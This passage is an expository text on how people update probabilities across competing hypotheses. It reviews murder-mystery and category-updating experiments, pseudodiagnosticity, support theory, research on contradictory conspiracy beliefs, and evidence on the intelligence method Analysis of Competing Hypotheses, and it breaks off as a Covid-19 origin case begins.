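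The second experiment varied the timing of the alibi. On Shafer's account, an alibi should matter more after several clues, when some belief already rests on pairs such as "A or B". Each of 120 students solved two mysteries with five suspects, and the alibi came after 5, 10 or 15 clues. The analysis excluded the 15-clue condition because few students requested that many. Students requested an average of 13.2 clues when the alibi came early and 12.4 when it came later, but the difference was again not significant. About 47% of their revisions were one-sided, as in the first experiment, but these became rarer as clues accumulated.

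The third experiment addressed two objections. Solvers might respond to an alibi by demanding more certainty, which would hide any reduction in the number of clues they needed, so another 120 students received exactly 15 clues for each mystery. The earlier clues had each concerned a single suspect, which may have encouraged people to consider the suspects one at a time, so in some versions 20% or 40% of the available clues concerned more than one suspect. One such clue was that the gardener had taught another suspect how to kill weeds. In every version, students made about four one-sided revisions each.

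These results count against the Bayesian account and, less clearly, against Shafer's. The independence hypothesis predicted that none of the changes would make a difference, but Van Wallendael and Hastie acknowledge that such null results are hardly conclusive. Shafer's account more easily explains why one-sided revisions became rarer, because in his account belief gathers on smaller groups of suspects as clues arrive. To explain this, defenders of the independence hypothesis have to add the assumption that people change their method once few suspects remain.

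The researchers suggest that people may treat hypotheses separately because lists in everyday life are rarely complete. If four suspects each have a 5% probability of guilt, and there is an 80% probability that the culprit is someone not on the list, clearing one suspect raises each of the others only to 5.3%, so leaving their probabilities unchanged is nearly right. These students, however, knew the list was complete.

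### Miss Marple and the category "men"

Van Wallendael and Hastie let the ratings add up to any total. In *Category-based updating*, Zhao and Osherson (2013) used a computer program that accepted only probabilities adding up to 100%, so people had to reassign any probability that one hypothesis lost. Zhao and Osherson wanted to know which hypotheses people would give it to.

In one example, Miss Marple sees a crime from afar and has the impression that the culprit was a man. There are four male and four female suspects. She gives Albert and Charles 17% each, Bruce and David 18% each, and the women 7% or 8% each, for a total of 70% on the men. David then turns out to have a solid alibi. Miss Marple still thinks she saw a man, so she keeps the men at 70% and divides David's 18% among the other three in proportion to their probabilities. By Bayes's theorem, all seven remaining suspects should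 share the 18%.

| | Albert | All men | All women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alibi | 17% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Leaving the other suspects alone | 17% | 52% | 30% | 82% |
| Miss Marple's rule | 22.9% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Bayes's theorem | 20.7% | 63.4% | 36.6% | 100% |

The table's second row shows what someone would do if they treated each suspect independently, as many of the students in the murder mysteries did. That person and Miss Marple make different mistakes, but both leave the women at 30%.

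Miss Marple's glimpse of the culprit doesn't justify her rule. Suppose she would have suspected all eight people equally without the glimpse, and that it favours any man over any woman by 7 to 3. If she had heard about David's alibi first, three men and four women would have remained. The glimpse would then have made the odds of a man 3 × 7 to 4 × 3, or about 64%.

Her rule would be right if the news about David were equally probable whether the culprit was a man or a woman. An ordinary alibi doesn't meet this condition, because David could not have had it if he were guilty, and he is one of the men. But suppose the news comes from an informant who knows the culprit and has promised to name one innocent man. If a woman is guilty, the informant picks David from four innocent men, with a probability of 1/4. If a man other than David is guilty, there are three innocent men to pick from, and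 the probability is 1/3. If David is guilty, it is zero. When the four men are equally suspect, the average for a male culprit is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) ÷ 4, which is also 1/4. The men therefore stay at 70%. (This is the structure of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door that he knows has no prize behind it.)

The rule would also be right if somebody had decided to send a man and then picked one who was free that night. If David was in hospital, another man would have got the job, and Miss Marple would learn nothing about the culprit's sex from David's absence.

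In Zhao and Osherson's first experiment, 41 Princeton students saw 100 objects, each for a tenth of a second. There were eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and line texture, and in each trial four kinds with the same colour or shape appeared more often than the others. The computer then drew one more object without showing it. The students gave the probability that it was of each kind, learned one kind that it was not, and gave their probabilities again.

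The researchers kept the trials in which a student had rated all four members of one category above all four of the others. For each trial, they calculated the answers that Miss Marple's rule and Bayes's theorem would give from the student's starting figures. When the excluded kind belonged to the more probable category, the student's new figures were closer to Miss Marple's answer in 91 of 131 trials. In 57 of those trials, the category's total had not changed. When the excluded kind belonged to the less probable category, the new figures were closer to the Bayesian answer in 78 of 124 trials.

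The second experiment replaced the flashing objects with general knowledge. Thirty students judged, for example, which of four headphones and four satellite navigation devices was the most expensive, and then learned that one of the items was not. When the excluded item came from the more probable category, Miss Marple's rule came closer to their judgments in 64 of 90 trials. When it came from the less probable category, Bayes's theorem came closer in 42 of 60.

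Neither rule describes the students' judgments exactly. In the first experiment, when the excluded kind came from the more probable category, the average error was 0.167 for Miss Marple's rule and 0.184 for Bayes's theorem. Zhao and Osherson think that many students compromised between the two. They suggest that people sometimes believe in a category first and in its members only because of it, so that credence "flows down" from "men" to Albert. This would explain why people keep a category's probability only when they are fairly confident of it.

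Applying the rule repeatedly can cause serious errors. If Charles and Bruce also produced alibis, Miss Marple would put Albert at 70%, although the Bayesian figure is 36%. If Albert then produced one too, she would have no man left to assign the 70% to. Somebody who treats "arson" this way can clear suspect after suspect without becoming any less sure of arson. Zhao and Osherson leave open how many exclusions would make people give up on the category.

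### Gathering evidence about one hypothesis

The students solving the murder mysteries preferred to ask about the suspect they already favoured. In the first experiment, 55% of their requests concerned this suspect and 28% concerned an unlikely one. A more specific habit, which psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity, is finding out how well one hypothesis predicts the evidence without finding out how well its rival predicts the same evidence.

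Michael Doherty and three colleagues introduced the term in 1979, after an experiment with an invented archaeological problem. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a later version that Kern and Doherty gave to 65 advanced medical students. In this version, a patient on an island has a fever and a rash, caused by either disease A or disease B, which are equally common there. The students could see how many people with disease A get a rash, and could peel off one sticker to reveal another figure.

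| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with a rash | 84% | hidden |
| Share of patients with a fever | hidden | hidden |

Doherty's team regarded the rash figure for disease B as the only useful choice, because the likelihood ratio for the rash can't be calculated without it. Only 11 of the 65 students chose it in both of their two problems. Most people in such experiments choose a second figure for disease A.

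Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi, in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual choice is often the best one. They assume that the students know nothing about the hidden figures, so each figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% and averages 50%. The visible 84% then favors disease A by odds of 0.84 to 0.5, a probability of 63%, so a student who had to answer now should say A.

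Another figure is useful only if it might change this answer. The rash figure for B would do so only if it were above 84%, and even 100% would make B only 54% probable. The fever figure for A would do so if it were below about 30%, and a figure near zero would almost rule A out. By Crupi and colleagues' formulas, looking up the fever figure for A raises the student's chance of a correct diagnosis by 5.6 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for either figure for B.

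If the visible figure is below 50%, disease B is more probable, and looking up a figure for B is the better choice. People tend to follow this pattern. In 1993 experiments by Mynatt and colleagues, 59% of participants chose a second figure for the same hypothesis when the visible figure was 65%, and 57% chose a figure for the other hypothesis when it was 35%.

Crupi and colleagues' result holds only if the students knew nothing about the hidden figures. If they had known that nearly everybody with either disease gets a fever, neither fever figure could have changed the diagnosis, and the rash figure for B would have been the only one worth seeing. Real investigators usually know something of this kind. Crupi and colleagues conclude only that these experiments can't distinguish a bias from good reasoning, not that people judge evidence well.

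People do better when somebody sets out the comparison for them. In a 1986 study by Skov and Sherman, participants had to identify a creature on an imaginary planet as a Glom or a Fizo, using a list of how common each feature was in both groups. For example, 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wore hula hoops, while 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos ate iron ore. Participants strongly preferred to ask about features that separate the groups well, like the hula hoops. Doherty and colleagues conclude that people can use a comparison they are given but often don't look for a missing one. A table with a likelihood for every hypothesis, like those for the factory fire, makes the missing figures obvious.

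### Spelling out the members of a category

People's judgements also depend on how someone describes the hypotheses. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is then:

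s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory's main claim is that a category has at least as much support when someone lists its members as when someone names it as a whole. A list reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook and makes each one more vivid.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. The separate judgements were closer to the truth here, since more than nine deaths in ten have natural causes. But because listing causes separately can raise their total probability, whoever draws up the list can influence the answer.

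Suppose "arson" has a support of 30 and "accident" a support of 70, so people put the probability of arson at 30%. If "the owner", "the competitor" and "the worker" each have a support of 20 when named as possible arsonists, their total support is 60, and people will put the probability of arson at 60 ÷ 130, or 46%.

Under support theory, the judged probabilities of two exhaustive alternatives add up to 100%, but those of three or more can add up to more than 100%. This agrees with Teigen's results and with the high ratings in the murder mysteries, because people compare each suspect with a vaguely imagined "somebody else" and give that alternative too little support.

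In later experiments by Sloman and colleagues (2004), listing typical examples of a category did not raise its judged probability, and listing untypical ones lowered it. They proposed that people already think of typical members when they hear a category's name, while untypical examples direct their attention to improbable cases. On this account, someone who argued for arson but listed only far-fetched suspects would make arson seem less likely to listeners.

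Judged probabilities can also add up to less than 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) told people that gasoline and alcohol freeze at different temperatures, then asked some for the probability that gasoline's freezing point is higher and others for the probability that alcohol's is. When people know almost nothing about a question like this, neither statement seems to have any evidence behind it, so both probabilities tend to be low. The total can therefore be too high or too low, and people have to add up their own probabilities to check whether they are consistent.

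### Contradictory conspiracy theories

The best-known claim that people accept incompatible hypotheses comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) reported two studies. In one, participants rated statements about the death of Princess Diana on a scale from 1 to 7. The more they agreed that a rogue cell in the British secret service had killed her, the more they agreed that she had faked her own death. In the other, 102 participants rated theories about Osama bin Laden. Those who gave more credence to the theory that he had died before the American raid also gave more credence to the theory that he was still alive. Other academics and journalists reported that conspiracy theorists believe both theories at once.

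The correlations don't show that anyone believes both that Diana was murdered and that she faked her death. Suppose one person gives murder a probability of 20% and a faked death 5%, while another gives them 2% and 0.5%. Both people are consistent, and both think Diana most probably died in an accident, but the first thinks each theory ten times as probable as the second does. In a large group of such people, agreement with one theory would correlate with agreement with the other, although nobody believed either.

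Hagen (2018) makes this objection in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, using the researchers' own figures. Participants rated the faked-death theory 1.52 out of 7 on average, so even someone who chose 2 was relatively favourable to it. In the bin Laden study, participants rated how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering each theory was, and two rival theories can both be worth considering. Hagen also cites Lee Basham's example of somebody who has lost a key ring and suspects that it is at the front door, but also that it is in the kitchen, without believing that it is in both places.

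The analysis in the bin Laden study itself supports Hagen's reading. The correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for how strongly participants believed that the authorities were hiding something. That claim covers a bundle of theories, and a person who finds it more probable can reasonably raise the probability of several of them.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested whether the correlation comes from believers at all. In four studies with 7,641 adults, they asked people about pairs of incompatible theories and also whether they accepted the official account. Over all participants, the average correlation between the two theories was 0.40. Among those who accepted the official account it was 0.43, mainly because people who reject both theories give both low ratings. Among those who rejected the official account it was −0.13, and −0.25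 for pairs in which one theory had the person dead and the other alive.

If people were consistent, their beliefs in rival theories would be negatively correlated. Somebody who has almost ruled out the accident has nearly 100% to divide among the other explanations, so a higher probability for murder leaves less for a faked death. In the first study, the 224 people who rejected the official account of Diana's death rated murder by the government at 3.68 out of 5 on average and a faked death at 1.31, so they had largely chosen one theory. In the Dutch study, which let people answer that they were unsure about the official account, the correlation among the unsure was positive, between 0.21 and 0.37, which fits the idea that they gave some credence to several possibilities.

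### More than 100%

Correlations between people can't show whether any one person's beliefs are consistent. In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) therefore converted each person's ratings into probabilities, from 0 for the strongest disagreement to 1 for the strongest agreement, and checked whether that person's probabilities for two incompatible theories added up to more than 1. Under this test, a person can consistently suspect both theories if the total is 1 or less.

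They applied the test to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants, including studies by van Prooijen and colleagues. Of the participants who scored high on a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, 58% exceeded the limit on at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of those who scored low. In their statistical model, the probability of exceeding the limit rose from 3% for the least conspiratorial participants to 91% for the most.

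These percentages overestimate how many people believe both theories. The total can exceed 100% when someone believes only one, for example with 80% for murder and 30% for a faked death. Converting ratings to percentages makes this more likely. On a five-point scale, a rating of 4 counts as 75% and the midpoint, 3, as 50%, so someone who leans towards one theory and is undecided about the other already totals 125%. The test also counts people who exceeded 100% on even one of up to eight pairs. In van Prooijen and colleagues' data, fewer than 3% of participants on average agreed with both theories in a pair.

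To avoid the conversion, Miani and colleagues ran a new experiment in which 469 Americans gave percentages directly. They read about invented events, such as the disappearance of a politician's daughter during a skiing holiday, and judged two explanations of each. Some pairs described two conspiracies, for example that her father had hidden her to misuse public funds, or that she had escaped from people who secretly forced her to work. Other pairs described two accidents, such as a fall and an avalanche. More conspiratorial participants were more likely to give two conspiracies percentages that added up to more than 100%, but this was not true for two accidents.

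The participants also judged the probabilities of some statements and their negations, and each pair must add up to 100%. More conspiratorial participants broke this rule more often, whether the statement concerned a conspiracy or an accident. Miani and colleagues conclude that conspiratorial people check their answers for consistency less carefully, and that their distrust of official accounts leads them to give a higher probability to every theory that contradicts those accounts.

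The experiment is good evidence that a conspiratorial outlook is associated with inconsistent probabilities. But other people are inconsistent too. Students solving a murder mystery gave one suspect 90% and another 80%, though they had no theory to defend. When someone's probabilities for rival theories add up to more than 100%, the person may believe both theories or may simply never have compared them.

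### Whether holding several theories can be rational

Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, argue that people who hold several incompatible conspiracy theories may be reasoning correctly from unusual starting points. Their argument rests on the fact that evidence tests a hypothesis only in combination with other assumptions. Photographs of Diana's funeral refute the combination of "Diana is alive" (h) and "the media report reliably" (a), but they don't settle which of the two is false. If the photographs do nothing except refute this combination, the new probability of h is:

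P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] ÷ [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)]

Two people can both follow the rules of probability and still reach different conclusions from the same photographs. Suppose each gives a prior of 20% to h, the hypothesis that Diana is alive. The first thinks the media would probably be reliable (a) even if she were alive, and sets P(a given h) at 0.9, so the photographs lower the probability of h to 2.4%. The second thinks hiding a living princess would require a cover-up, and sets P(a given h) at 0.1, so the photographs lower it only to 18.4%.

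The photographs should lower h somewhat more than the formula implies. The formula treats them as equally probable whether Diana died or faked her death with the media's help, but a cover-up might fail to produce a convincing funeral.

A general belief in a cover-up can also support several theories at once. Proof that officials had lied about the crash might raise the probability of murder from 2% to 10% and of a faked death from 0.5% to 2.5%, while lowering that of an accident from 97.5% to 87.5%. Murder and a faked death are both still improbable, and a person who holds these probabilities has made no mistake.

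Poth and Dolega also say that even outright belief in both theories need not be irrational, because "Diana is alive" and "Diana is dead" need not depend directly on each other. This goes too far, because the two statements are each other's negations, so anything that raises the probability of one must lower that of the other. "She was murdered" and "she faked her death" can both become more probable if an accident becomes less probable, but they can't both be more probable than not. The argument therefore holds for people who suspect several theories, but not for people who believe two incompatible ones.

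Following the rules doesn't make a belief reasonable if the starting probabilities are poor. Poth and Dolega accept that people who keep inventing new assumptions to protect a theory can be irrational in the long run, because better-supported beliefs should eventually win. They contrast the suspicion of a cover-up in the Watergate affair, a successful rescue that later evidence confirmed, with rescues that lead to no confirmed predictions.

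Inconsistent beliefs are hard to correct. Miani and colleagues report that Petrović and Žeželj tried training people to spot inconsistencies, asking them to reconcile incompatible claims, and confronting them with their own contradictory answers. None of these methods made people less likely to endorse incompatible statements, largely because people explained the conflict away. Miani and colleagues suggest putting two incompatible theories into a single question, such as whether bin Laden is both dead and alive, so that people have to compare them to answer.

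## Scoring hypotheses in a matrix

People often judge each suspect separately, so some organisations train their staff to lay the hypotheses out side by side. Richards Heuer (1999), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describes one such method, which he developed for intelligence analysts. American and British manuals for analysts recommend it, usually under the abbreviation ACH.

### The eight steps

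1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to distinguish them.
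5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them.
6. Ask how the ranking would change if a few crucial items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how probable all the hypotheses are, not only the leading one.
8. Say which future events would change the conclusion.

In step 3, the analyst works across the rows, comparing one item of evidence with every hypothesis before moving to the next item. Otherwise an item can seem to support a favourite hypothesis when it fits the others just as well. Heuer's example is a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

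In step 5, the analyst counts the conflicts in each hypothesis's column. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely. Evidence that fits a hypothesis counts for much less, because anyone can compile a long list of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis.

Heuer also wants analysts to ask whether they could expect to see evidence for a hypothesis if it were true. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested one. Heuer thinks a grid would have included the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations. The lack of visible preparations would not have counted against that hypothesis.

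### The factory fire in a grid

Suppose the fire investigators mark a clue as consistent with a hypothesis if they gave the clue a likelihood of 0.5 under that hypothesis, and as conflicting with it if they gave the clue 0.05.

| Clue | Owner | Competitor | Dismissed worker | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | consistent | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| Van | conflict | consistent | conflict | conflict |
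| Key card | conflict | conflict | consistent | conflict |
| Number of conflicts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The grid prevents the mistake that gave arson a factor of 1,000, because each suspect is checked against all three clues. But an investigator who gave "arson" a single column would find no conflicts in it, since each clue fits at least one arsonist. Heuer advises analysts with more than seven hypotheses to consider grouping some of them at first, which could bring the mistake back.

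The grid ranks every arsonist above the accident. This is correct with the original priors, which give each arsonist a posterior of 27% and the accident 19%. The grid would be the same if each arsonist had started at 1% and the accident at 97%, but the accident would then be 76% probable after the three clues, and each arsonist about 8%.

Heuer tells analysts to list their assumptions as evidence, so the investigators could add a row for the base rate, but one row would give it too little weight. "Most factory fires are accidents" would conflict with each arson hypothesis, and all four hypotheses would tie at three conflicts. In this grid one conflict represents a factor of ten, so odds of 97 to 1 should count as about two conflicts. To weight the base rate correctly, the investigators need to know what factor a conflict represents, which the grid doesn't show.

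The grid also has no total for arson. Splitting the competitor hypothesis into "acted in person" and "hired someone" would put four arson hypotheses above the accident instead of three, without any new evidence. The investigators can't add up ranks, so they can't use them to judge whether the fire was arson.

### When counting conflicts works

Counting conflicts gives the correct ranking under certain conditions. Suppose that there are n independent clues, every "consistent" stands for the same likelihood h, and every "conflict" stands for the same lower likelihood l. A hypothesis with m conflicts then has this likelihood for all the evidence:

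h^(n − m) × l^m

Each additional conflict multiplies the likelihood by l ÷ h, so the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts has the highest likelihood. If the priors are also equal, it has the highest posterior.

Ranking hypotheses by their number of conflicts can fail when some conflicts are stronger than others. If an arsonist would choose a quiet night, a clue pointing to one suspect has a likelihood of 0.01 if another suspect is guilty and 0.05 if the fire was an accident. The three clues together then favour the accident over each suspect by 2.5 to 1, but each suspect still has two conflicts and the accident has three. Analysts can count a strong conflict twice, which would give each suspect four points against and the accident three, but they must then decide which conflicts are strong.

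Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show how much this decision can matter. Three analysts agree that five items conflict mildly with hypothesis A and that three items conflict more seriously with B. One marks all three items against B as strong conflicts, another marks two of them, and the third marks none. A therefore has five points in every grid, while B has six, five or three. The first analyst ranks A as more probable, the second has a tie, and the third ranks B as more probable. (The paper gives the first and third verdicts the wrong way round.)

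Ignoring favourable evidence also causes errors. In another of their examples, four of five items are highly consistent with hypothesis A and one is highly inconsistent, while B has three neutral items, one consistent and one inconsistent. ACH ranks B first, but if the five ratings, from highly consistent to highly inconsistent, stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the evidence is nearly twice as probable under A as under B.

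Heuer's preference for conflicts comes from the idea that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. Mandel and colleagues reply that the philosopher Karl Popper meant this to apply to universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Evidence rarely rules out a claim about one event, such as who started a fire. When it does, as with the owner who was under anaesthetic, counting conflicts may understate the evidence, because one decisive conflict outweighs any number of mild ones.

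Dependent clues can also distort the count. If the investigators add a row for the photograph of the worker at the gate, the worker has two conflicts and the accident has four. This count gives the photograph as much weight as the key card, although the photograph adds little once the investigators know about the card. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report an experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the redundancy more obvious strengthened this tendency.

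### A test with fifty analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn ACH and use it on a problem or to solve the same problem in their own way. Mandel and colleagues' 2018 paper reports further results from the same experiment, so the two papers aren't independent tests.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes, Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They knew twelve facts about him, such as that he was under 40, and how common each feature was in each tribe. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes's theorem gives a probability of 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

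On the twelve facts alone, Acanda has the highest likelihood, slightly above Conda's. An analyst who ignored the base rates, which are the tribes' sizes, but did everything else perfectly would name Acanda, the least probable tribe. Counting conflicts doesn't work either. If every likelihood below 50% counts as a conflict, Acanda, Bango and Conda tie at five and Dengo has seven, although Dengo is the second most probable tribe. The first three still tie if likelihoods of 10% or less count double.

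| Result | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Took some account of how well the facts distinguish the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

The method had clear benefits in the first two rows. Mandel and colleagues also asked the analysts to rate how useful each fact was, and compared the ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group, so analysts apparently learned to see which evidence mattered by going through the rows.

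ACH did not help the analysts reach better conclusions. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the control group's by 21, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with ACH changing the average error by anything from a 2-point reduction to an 11-point increase. In the control group, analysts who were better at rating the usefulness of the facts also gave more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no such connection. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH focuses analysts' attention on each item of evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining the items.

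Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed that rule and relied solely on conflicts, while 19 added up consistent and inconsistent evidence. The experiment therefore tested ACH as trained analysts used it, and the method might perform differently if analysts followed it exactly.

The test also included two bundles, the hostile tribes (Acanda and Conda) and the friendly tribes (the other two). In both groups of analysts, the probabilities for "hostile" and "friendly" added up to nearly 100% on average. Yet the analysts gave the four individual tribes far more in total, so the members of the bundles received more than the bundles themselves. ACH users did this somewhat more, though the difference was not quite significant.

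### Other tests

Some early results favoured the method. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) describes a paper from 2000 in which Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared ACH with less formal approaches and found a significant advantage for it. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that ACH reduced people's tendency to read new evidence as support for the hypothesis they had first favoured. It did so only for people without experience of analysis, who had shown more of this bias to begin with. The study divided 24 people among four conditions, so its result is weak evidence either way.

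Later experiments have mostly found no benefit. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a step-by-step method for applying Bayes's theorem. Neither made people's probabilities more accurate or helped them deal with correlated evidence, and ACH made the probabilities less coherent. Averages of several people's probabilities were also more accurate before those people used ACH than after. Karvetski and Mandel also report an experiment by Whitesmith (2019), in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received evidence.

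Maegherman and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose further evidence. Both the students trained in ACH and those who only read about cognitive bias preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. The study was also a poor test of the grid, because only about a third of the ACH group reported using it.

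The newest experiment, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), tests only the layout. It gave 161 university students and staff two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. People who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while those who counted conflicts, or weighed both kinds, would choose B. With hypotheses in columns, as in Heuer's grid, 62% chose A, and with the same information as text, 67% did. With hypotheses in rows, only 39% chose A. People may find it easier to read along a row and consider one hypothesis at a time.

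The same researchers gave problems of this kind to 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets. About two thirds weighed both supporting and conflicting evidence, 19% used only supporting evidence and 15% used only conflicting evidence. When a change in the credibility of the evidence made the other hypothesis the better one, 98% of those who weighed both kinds switched to it, compared with a third of those who used only conflicting evidence. That last group had only nine people, but the result suggests that Heuer's rule can lead analysts to discard information that many of them would otherwise use.

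Researchers from one small circle ran most of the unfavourable experiments, although Whitesmith and Maegherman's team worked separately. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that Heuer's approach attributes failures to psychological bias and neglects errors of logic.

### Replies in the method's defence

Defenders can object that the tribe problem was unrealistic, because real analysts seldom have a complete list of hypotheses or exact frequencies. Dhami, Belton and Mandel answer that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. Their answer is plausible but not conclusive, since a grid might be most useful for organising scattered reports.

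Karvetski and Mandel tested a more realistic case with 227 Canadian graduates, who were not professional analysts. Participants judged whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using background checks with findings of "likely" or "highly likely" and informants with coded reliability ratings. ACH made their probabilities no more coherent on any measure. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, and ACH users' answers to the two halves of a pair differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for participants who didn't use it. That difference was of borderline statistical significance. Evidence that favoured neither hypothesis also affected ACH users' ratings, about a third as much as perfectly reliable evidence did.

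Another reply is that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to supply probabilities. Mandel and colleagues therefore compared each analyst's ranking of the tribes with the correct one. The correlation averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, a difference too small to show an advantage.

Heuer calls the count of conflicts only a rough ranking and writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He advises analysts who disagree with the matrix to look for factors it omits and add them. This lets good judgement correct a crude count, but it also lets an analyst with a favourite hypothesis add rows until that hypothesis comes out ahead. The matrix then records the analyst's opinion instead of testing it.

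The record still helps colleagues see which cell they disagree about. Heuer considers this one of the method's main advantages for teams, though researchers have hardly tested it. In one study of nine three-person groups, bias persisted, but every group used a collaborative version of ACH, so the study can't show whether groups without it would have done worse.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, reject another argument made by intelligence officials, that a structured method is better than nothing. The higher totals in the tribe experiment suggest that a method can do some harm, and doing nothing is not the only alternative to using one.

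### Likelihoods in the cells

Heuer mentions that analysts may replace the marks with likelihoods. An investigator can then do the full calculation for the fire by multiplying the likelihoods in each column together with that hypothesis's prior. The row rule still applies, and the likelihoods record differences of degree that the marks leave out.

Multiplying the likelihoods matters because a likelihood of zero should eliminate a hypothesis. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel, a British defence manual has analysts estimate the same likelihoods but convert them to scores from 0 to 4 and add these up. A suspect with a perfect alibi would then score 0 on that row and lose at most four points, instead of being eliminated.

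Getting people to fill in such a grid well is harder than designing it. The step-by-step Bayesian method that Karvetski and colleagues tested didn't make judgements more accurate. But training can make them more coherent. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts how to lay out the numbers of a problem. Their probabilities then came closer to the values given by Bayes's theorem and to adding up to 100%. Before the instruction, 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable, and afterwards 83% did.

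### Making judgements add up to 100%

A simpler remedy is to correct people's probabilities after they give them. Suppose an analyst gives four exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%. One method finds the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%, here by subtracting 5 points from each to get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Another divides each probability by the total, giving about 17%, 25%, 33% and 25%. Dividing preserves the ratios between the probabilities, as Bayes's theorem does when evidence rules out only other hypotheses.

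Mandel and colleagues applied the first method to the tribe judgements and reduced the average error from 23 to 15 points. Dividing by the total reduced it to 13. The correction helped the ACH group more, because its totals were further from 100%, and afterwards the two groups were about equally accurate. Averaging the corrected judgements of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging those of just three analysts achieved most of the gain. Karvetski and colleagues also found large improvements from correcting and averaging.

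Some of this improvement has nothing to do with the analysts' knowledge. The same correction reduced the error of randomly generated probabilities from 33 to 21 points, because random numbers for four hypotheses usually add up to far more than 100%. Averaging random numbers also reduced their error, but only averaging the analysts' judgements improved the order of the tribes.

The correction is valid only if the list of hypotheses is exhaustive. It can't restore a base rate that the analyst ignored, because it changes only the total and doesn't show which hypothesis should get a larger share.

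A graphical aid can make probabilities add up to 100% while people are still thinking. On a pie chart, for example, enlarging one suspect's slice shrinks another's. In *A comparison of elicitation methods for probabilistic multiple hypothesis revision*, Emby (2009) tested an aid that enforced this total. Practising auditors revised the probabilities of several suspects in a fraud case. One group used the aid without instruction, another used a separate scale for each suspect after lessons in probability, and a comparison group used the scales without lessons.

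The lessons taught auditors to make their probabilities add up to 100%, but the auditors still often broke Bayes's theorem. They didn't adjust the other suspects' probabilities when one changed, and they sometimes raised a suspect's probability after setting it to zero, which the theorem rules out. Auditors with the graphical aid adjusted all the suspects' probabilities together and never raised one from zero.

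These patterns are closer to Bayes's theorem, but a fixed total doesn't ensure that the probability goes to the right suspects. Zhao and Osherson's program also accepted only totals of 100%, and many people still gave a cleared man's share to the other men. An aid for a bundle like the arson case would need to show the accident as one of the slices and enlarge it in proportion whenever an alibi clears a suspect.

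## A worked case, the origin of Covid-19

The factory fire example supplied the likelihoods, but people who argue over the origin of Covid-19 have to estimate theirs from incomplete records. Several have published their estimates. The first known cases appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people. Some people think the virus, SARS-CoV-2, escaped from a laboratory, and others think it came to humans from an animal.

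### The members on each side

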